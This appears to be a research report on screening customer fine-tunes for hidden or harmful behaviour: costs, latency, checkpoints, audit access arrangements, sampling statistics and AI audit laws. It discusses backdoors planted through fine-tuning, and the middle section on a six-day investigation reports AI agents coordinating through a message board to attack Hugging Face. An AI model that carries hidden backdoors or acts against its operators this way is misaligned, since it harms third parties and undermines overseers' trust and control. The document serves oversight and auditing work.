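Reinforcement fine-tuning jobs leave the most room in the budget for examining the tuned model, and their files also show the least about what it learned. In OpenAI's published log, one of the job's 20 steps produced 1.7 million tokens of reasoning. If the others were similar, the model wrote about 34 million tokens, and writing and learning from them takes about 6N operations per token. ADL would add 0.05 per cent to the compute. Microsoft pauses these jobs once they reach $5,000. Ten audits and a review, together costing $10 or somewhat more,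 would add about 0.2 per cent to that.

### Hundreds of thousands of jobs

OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the roughly eight months since August 2023. If the total was 300,000, OpenAI averaged about 1,250 jobs a day. The figure is old and OpenAI is closing the service, but it gives an idea of how busy a popular service can get.

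Suppose a provider screens 300,000 jobs and one in a thousand is harmful. The next table compares auditing all of them with the two-stage design, in which the agent audits only the top tenth. The assumed costs are 40 cents for each internal comparison, $1 for each audit, and $200 for each flag that a person reviews (two hours at $100 an hour). The flag counts come from the earlier 10,000-job example, multiplied by 30.

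| | Agent audits every job | Comparison first, agent audits the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Internal comparisons | none | $120,000 |
| Agent audits | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Flags for a person to review | 3,168 | 435 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $634,000 | $87,000 |
| Total | $934,000 | $237,000 |
| Total per job | $3.11 | $0.79 |

When the agent audits every job, human review costs twice as much as the agent, and reviewers spend most of their time on harmless jobs. The two-stage design saves about $700,000, mainly because it sends reviewers fewer false alarms, but partly because it catches fewer harmful jobs. The flag counts are based on the performance of the full set of tools, so $1 per audit is too low. At $3 per audit, the cost in the first column would rise by $600,000 and the cost in the second by $60,000.

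Running ten audits and a review on every job would cost at least $3 million but would save only about $600,000 of reviewers' time, even if it removed every false alarm. It makes more sense to run the ten audits and review after a single audit has flagged a job. For the 435 flags in the second column, this would cost a little over $4,350, less than the price of 25 human reviews. The provider would have to test how well the method sorts flagged jobs, because Egler and colleagues tried it only on complete sets of harmful and harmless jobs.

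Screening needs only modest hardware. At 480 GPU-seconds each, 300,000 comparisons in eight months would keep about seven GPUs busy continuously. If the fine-tunes are adapters and nothing has to be reloaded, the computation alone would occupy less than half of one GPU. Demand comes in bursts, so the provider needs spare capacity or has to let some jobs wait.

### How long the customer waits

The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* gives times for a real job on GPT-4.1 mini. The job's safety evaluation malfunctioned, so the time for that stage may not be typical.

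| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the files | 7 seconds | Job log |
| Train the model | 47 minutes | Job log |
| OpenAI's evaluation, first attempt | 11 minutes | Job log |
| Weight readouts from an adapter | Seconds | Estimate |
| Activation comparison, including loading | About 1 minute | Estimate |
| One agent audit | Several minutes | Egler and colleagues |
| Ten audits at the same time, then a review | Perhaps twice as long as one audit | Estimate |
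| Review by a person | Hours or days | Estimate |

If the internal comparison takes one minute and the audit takes eight, running them after OpenAI's evaluation would add nine minutes to a job that already took about an hour. The same nine minutes would lengthen the 15-minute sample job by about 60 per cent. The provider can avoid most of this delay by running the new checks alongside the existing evaluation, since both need only the finished model. If the evaluation takes 11 minutes, the customer waits no longer than before.

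While the model trains, the agent can also read the training file, form its hypotheses and write its test questions. It can then ask the tuned model those questions as soon as training ends. In the two-stage design, nine tenths of customers wait only for the internal comparison.

Customers of these services already face delays that are longer and less predictable than a few minutes of screening. OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) records that high load slowed jobs from late on 26 September 2025, and that the service fully recovered about 21 and a half hours later. Screening would hardly matter on such a day unless it had to queue for the same GPUs, which a provider could avoid by reserving a small number of GPUs for it.

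Human review causes the long delays. With the agent's 1 per cent false alarm rate, one honest customer in a hundred might wait a day or more for a model that finished training in 15 minutes. A published deadline for the review would help that customer more than a faster comparison.

### Checkpoints

Checking all three checkpoints that OpenAI keeps for a customer triples the compute for the activation comparison to 75 GPU-seconds, which costs about 6 cents. Auditing all three would cost $3.

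A clean result for one checkpoint doesn't clear the next, because a backdoor can form between them, as happened in Zhong and Raghunathan's test models. Screening only the last checkpoint can also miss problems in earlier ones, since later training can hide or weaken behavior that an earlier checkpoint still has.

A sensible compromise is to decompose the weights of the finished model and its two earlier checkpoints, which takes seconds, and see whether their main directions agree. If they do, the agent audits only the finished model. If an earlier checkpoint has a strong direction that the finished model lacks, the agent audits both. In the job log, both checkpoints appear at the same second as the finished model, so a provider that releases them together can screen all three before the customer can use any of them.

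The provider could also screen an earlier checkpoint only when the customer first asks for it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement introduced a page where customers could compare the answers of several checkpoints side by side, and screening them on first use would delay such a comparison by a minute or more. But many customers will only ever use the final model, so the provider would save the compute needed to screen checkpoints that are never requested.

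### Frequent retraining

If a shop retrains its support model every night on the day's conversations, the activation comparison costs about $7 a year and the audits cost $365. For a job of 75,000 tokens, the audits are likely to cost more than the training.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the money. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the shop's nightly jobs would produce three or four a year if the results were independent. They probably aren't, because each night's model closely resembles the last, so if something harmless in the shop's data looks suspicious to the agent, it may flag the model night after night. The provider should keep a record of the changes a reviewer has accepted, and alert the reviewer only to new changes or to accepted ones that have grown.

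The provider can save money by skipping the audit when a model has changed little since the last approved version. It still has to compare every version with the original base, because many small changes can add up to a large one. If the shop trains each new adapter on top of the previous ones, the shortcut works on all of them combined. After 30 nights, 30 rank-16 adapters have a combined rank of at most 480. Decomposing them takes about 3.9 billion operations per matrix, which is nearly a thousand times as many as for one adapter but about 140 times fewer than for a full decomposition.

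Auditing monthly, and again whenever the total change from the base model passes a limit, would cut the yearly cost from $365 to perhaps $15 or $20.

### Using a model while it is still training

Some services let customers send prompts to the model between training steps. This is useful for research and for reinforcement learning, where customers may want to score the model's answers with their own programs. But it also means they use the model before training ends, so a check after training comes too late.

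Repeating the activation comparison before every use would cost too much. Suppose a job trains on 3 million tokens in 1,746 steps, the number in the job log. One comparison per step would take about 12 GPU-hours, while training itself takes 50 GPU-minutes. One comparison every 100 steps would add 14 per cent. The earlier formula gives the interval for any budget. To keep the added work at 1 per cent when training an adapter, the provider can run ADL once every

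50,000 / (2 × 0.01) = 2.5 million training tokens

or every 1.25 million if it stops at the middle layer.

The weight readouts take little enough compute to repeat at every step. A provider could compute them each time the customer requests an answer and run the activation comparison early if a new theme appears near the top of the lists. The provider could run the agent at the end, or when the customer wants to make the model available to other people.

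Until then, the provider can limit what an unchecked model can do. It could accept prompts only from the account training the model, cap the number of answers per hour, and keep its strictest filters on. These limits would barely affect a researcher checking whether the model is learning, but they would prevent a customer from running a public chatbot on a model that never officially finishes training.

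## Letting outside auditors run the comparison

A provider that screens its own customers' fine-tunes also judges how well the screening works. An outside auditor could give customers and regulators an independent view, but would need access to things the provider or its customers keep secret.

### Whose secrets each comparison exposes

The provider wants to protect the base model's weights and architecture, while the customer wants to protect the training file and the tuned model, which may have memorised parts of that file.

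| Comparison | What the auditor needs | Provider's secrets exposed | Customer's secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions to both models | Permission to send prompts | Few, since customers can already query the base | How the tuned model behaves |
| Diff Mining | Full next-token scores from both models | Some information about the output step | Words that training made more likely |
| Weight readouts from an adapter | The adapter and the base model's output step | Number of layers, their width, and the output matrix | Everything the training changed |
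| Activation Difference Lens | Both models' activations, and the ability to alter them | Internal activations | Words and steered answers |
| Auditing agent | The training file and prompts to both models | Few | The whole training file |

To read an adapter's weights with the logit lens, an auditor needs only the adapter and two parts of the base model, the final normalisation and the vocabulary matrix. The provider may still object, because the adapter's shape reveals the model's width and number of layers.

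The training file helped the published auditing agent more than any other single tool, but it belongs to the customer. An audit that uses it can therefore need the customer's permission even if the provider's weights stay safe.

### Query access to both models

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor can only send prompts to the tuned model and its base. A customer who wants its model checked could give the auditor an account to do this. The auditor can then test whether the tuned model answers more harmful requests than the base, or recommends an airline that the base doesn't.

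*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and the results match how that system behaves in use. This access also largely settles whether the auditor tested the right model, since prompts sent to the same address as the customer's application are answered by the model that people actually use. The provider may have updated the public base model since the customer's fine-tuning job, so the auditor should ask for the exact version that the job started from.

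The provider can withhold the full next-token scores, the training file and any filter settings. Without the filter settings, an auditor can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. That matters on a service like Foundry, where the customer can adjust the filters later.

Query access is also weak at finding harmful jobs. Egler and colleagues' agent caught very few when it could only question the two models.

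### The argument over access to internals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which allows only queries. They use "white-box" for access that includes weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

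Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses tend to miss failures, such as backdoors, that need an unusual prompt. A developer who knows the test prompts can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can look for the cause of a fault if they have white-box access, and can trace it to particular examples if they have the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, and that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

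One objection to letting auditors look inside a model is security. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to reproduce the system. A leak could expose the developer's trade secrets and put the model in the hands of people who would misuse it. Some opponents also make a weaker argument, that auditors don't need to look inside. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

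Casper and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do. Employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. They concede that without legal backing, a developer might find it harder to enforce these agreements against auditors than against its own staff.

Academics largely accept the case for giving outside auditors deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can make such access possible. It also acknowledges remaining trade-offs with security and efficiency, and a gap between the facilities that could exist and those that do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received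 training data or model internals, and that the developer decided what access they had.

Tests on tuned models support only part of the case for looking inside the model, since Diff Mining and the most successful AuditBench tool both did well on some hidden behaviours without doing so. If an auditor of customer fine-tunes can ask for only one thing besides queries, it should probably be the training file.

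### Sending code and receiving readouts

A provider can let auditors use the internals without letting them see the weights. The auditor writes the comparison code, and the provider runs it and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They also describe a way to develop the code, in which the auditor works with mock versions of the model and data before submitting it to run on the real ones. For a fine-tuning audit, the work could go like this:

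1. The auditor takes an open model, trains an adapter with a planted behaviour, and writes code that finds it.
2. The provider reads the code and checks what it will return.
3. The provider runs the code on the customer's tuned model and its base.
4. The auditor receives the token readouts and some answers from the tuned model.

The readouts put the provider's weights at very little risk. An 80-layer model has 160 writer matrices. If the auditor receives a 20-word list for each sign of four directions per matrix, the report contains 25,600 words. Each word comes from a vocabulary of 150,000 and so conveys at most about 17 bits, which limits the whole report to no more than 55 kilobytes. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes, over three million times as much.

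Other outputs are riskier. If the code returned both the numbers going into a weight matrix and the numbers coming out, anyone with enough of these pairs could solve for the matrix. Casper and colleagues mention this danger and suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else settle the dispute. Agreeing on a fixed output format in advance, such as 20 words per direction, should prevent most disputes.

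The customer has less protection, because 55 kilobytes is more than enough to hold a business secret. If a drug company trained a model on unpublished trial reports, the first word in the readout could be the name of the drug. The provider could remove such words before releasing the results, but it could also remove embarrassing ones. It should therefore report how many words it removed, and a second auditor bound to secrecy could check a few of the deletions.

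This arrangement offers the least natural assurance about which model the provider tested, since the auditor never touches the machine. Several precautions can help:

- *A fingerprint of the weights.* When training ends, the provider computes a hash, a short number that changes if any weight in the file changes, and gives it to the customer or the auditor. The auditor's code computes the hash again during the comparison. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that the provider is serving that file to users.
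- *Answers from the live model.* The auditor sends some prompts to the customer's usual address and compares the answers with those returned by the code. Small numerical differences between machines can change an answer, so the auditor should compare many.
- *Planted jobs.* The auditor trains a few models through an ordinary customer account, with known changes, and includes them in the audit. If the provider can't tell which jobs are the auditor's, it can't give them special treatment.
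- *Sealed hardware.* Some chips can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a record of the code and data they loaded. The auditor then relies on the chip's maker instead of the provider's staff.

The auditor can also pair each planted job with a matching control model, because it wrote the training file and knows which answers to replace. If the screening flags both equally, it hasn't detected the hidden behaviour.

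### Six days inside OpenAI

An auditor on the provider's premises can follow up a strange result immediately, steer the model and ask the engineers what happened. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The closest AI precedent with a published account began after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

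Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope.

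The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for datasets. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI shared a second set of 1,196, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack. Some transcripts were in both sets.

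To check whether anything was still missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. An auditor of fine-tunes could likewise draw 100 random requests to tuned models from the provider's billing records and look for each model's screening result. If all 100 have one, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 per cent of such requests go to unscreened models.

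OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the high-level scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The public version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete and unedited, and saw no evidence of redaction.

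METR took no payment from OpenAI but did accept free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of their decisions while drafting and agreeing on redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who hopes to return to a fine-tuning provider each year would face the same pressure.

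The investigators also had far too much text to read and relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Auditors who open several hundred customers' training files will have the same difficulty. They should read a random sample of the material themselves and publish how often the agents were wrong about it.

This investigation covered OpenAI's own models, not customers' fine-tunes. But METR has set out what a fuller investigation would need, and much of it would also be useful for investigating a suspicious fine-tune. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data with automated classifiers. For still more thorough work, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which amounts to training a control model.

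### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face also prompted promises of permanent access for outside evaluators. In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving them ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same" (quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

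Six METR employees were in Anthropic's offices by mid-October. They have company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing the withheld information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps this team's work separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

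The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on customer data seems to rule out training files, and a cautious lawyer would probably apply it to tuned models too. The team may not find many tuned models at Anthropic anyway, because customers tune Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service. An auditor would presumably have to ask Amazon.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each on separate terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on one subject, OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold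 information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and will choose which employees Apollo can speak to.

Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilots fall short of the pledge.

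Goodfire's pilot comes closest to an internal comparison, since the company specialises in interpreting models' internals. Mother Jones quotes its promise of "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models for monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour. That description doesn't mention customers' models, and there is little time to add them because OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

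In November, Amodei proposed making such arrangements compulsory. The law outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Its effect on fine-tuning would depend largely on whether it excluded customer data, as Anthropic's own agreement does, and whether it covered companies that host other developers' models.

### Auditing a random sample of jobs

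An auditor can judge a provider's screening by checking a random sample of its tuned models. Suppose a provider released 10,000 tuned models in a year and claims to have screened them all. The provider first gives the auditor a complete list of jobs with a hash of each model, so that it can't change the list later. The auditor then picks 300 jobs at random, reruns the screening check on each, and compares the new result with the stored one.

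If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n jobs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So if a provider's failure rate is 1 per cent or more, the auditor has less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. One failure in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

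The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure it looks at. If its test catches only a share D of them, the limit becomes

about 1% / D

At the auditing agent's 56.2 per cent detection rate, finding no failures in 300 jobs supports an upper limit of about 1.8 per cent. The auditor would need to find no failures in 532 jobs to bring the limit back down to 1 per cent.

The auditor must also define what counts as a failure. A missing screening record and a stored readout that the auditor can't reproduce are both easy to recognise. For these failures, D should be close to 1, and the auditor can reliably tell from a sample of 300 whether the provider ran its checks.

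Harmful models that passed the screening are too rare for an auditor to find reliably by random sampling. If 10 of the 10,000 jobs are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 74 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore needs planted jobs to measure how much the screening catches. If the auditor plants 29 harmful jobs and the screening catches them all, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of jobs like those.

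Planting harmful jobs may break the provider's terms, so the auditor needs permission from someone at the company who doesn't run the screening. The planted behaviours can be fairly mild, such as weaker refusals or a hidden preference for one brand.

Rare job types need their own samples. If reinforcement fine-tuning makes up 2 per cent of jobs, a sample of 300 will include only about six, which is too few to support a useful limit. The auditor should also sample models the provider refused to release, since a random sample of released models contains no false alarms.

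The provider may withhold some of the chosen jobs, for example because a customer objects. The auditor should report how many and calculate the result as if they had all failed. If the provider withholds 12 of the 300 and the other 288 are fine, the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. This would give providers a good reason to withhold jobs only on strong grounds. The auditor can also judge the provider's reasons. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it read the original and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the published reasons for them.

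Missing records are probably a bigger obstacle to an outside audit than money. Rerunning an internal comparison and one agent audit on all 300 jobs would cost about $420 at the prices assumed earlier, but Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its safety evaluation, and customers may delete their models. A provider that expects an audit should store each job's readouts, scores and hash, and let the auditor draw a small sample every month while most of the models still exist.

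### Permission from customers

A provider's promise to keep training data private may allow its own staff and contractors to handle the data. An auditor who reports to the public is neither, so the provider should check its terms before giving an auditor access to files, tuned models or even readouts. The auditor's location matters too, because Microsoft evaluates tuned models in the customer's region and an auditor who opens a file elsewhere could break that arrangement.

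Asking each customer for consent would bias the sample, although it seems fair. A customer who trained a model for a forbidden purpose is unlikely to agree. If 60 per cent of customers consent, the auditor's result applies to them and gives little information about the rest.

A better solution is to include auditing in the terms for all new jobs. The terms could specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor may read, where the work takes place, and when the auditor must delete the material. For most jobs, the auditor's code could run in the customer's region and return only whether the fresh result matches the stored one. The auditor would read training files only when the results differ, or for a smaller random sample disclosed in the terms.

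### What the law requires

Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires independent audits of leading AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their internal controls and compliance with the law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

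The law doesn't appear to require anyone to inspect a customer's tuned model. The developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which includes mitigations, cybersecurity and outside evaluations, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If a developer commits in its framework to screening fine-tunes for help with weapons, the auditor would have to check whether it does so, and checking a random sample would be sensible. If the framework leaves out fine-tuning, the auditor may have no reason to look. In either case, a hidden preference for an airline is far outside the law's scope.

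A developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" model. A typical customer's fine-tune seems unlikely to count as a substantial modification. The 3-million-token job used in the cost estimates takes about 10¹⁸ operations, around a hundred-millionth of the law's threshold.

According to The X Radio, the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and private citizens can't sue under the law. The audits will start too late for many existing fine-tunes, including most of the tuned OpenAI models on Foundry.

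California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can check AI systems against state law. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't punish employees for whistleblowing, and the state can investigate violations and remove the auditor from the registry, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version describes the bill's purpose as preparing for audits that the law might require in future. A provider could use the registry to find a qualified auditor, but registration gives an auditor no right to enter a provider's offices or see a tuned model.

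Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This is broad enough to cover an internal comparison, but the article is about general-purpose models and doesn't mention customers' fine-tunes. The Commission could more plausibly use it to examine how a provider controls fine-tuning of a powerful base model, with some tuned versions as evidence, than to investigate one shop's chatbot.
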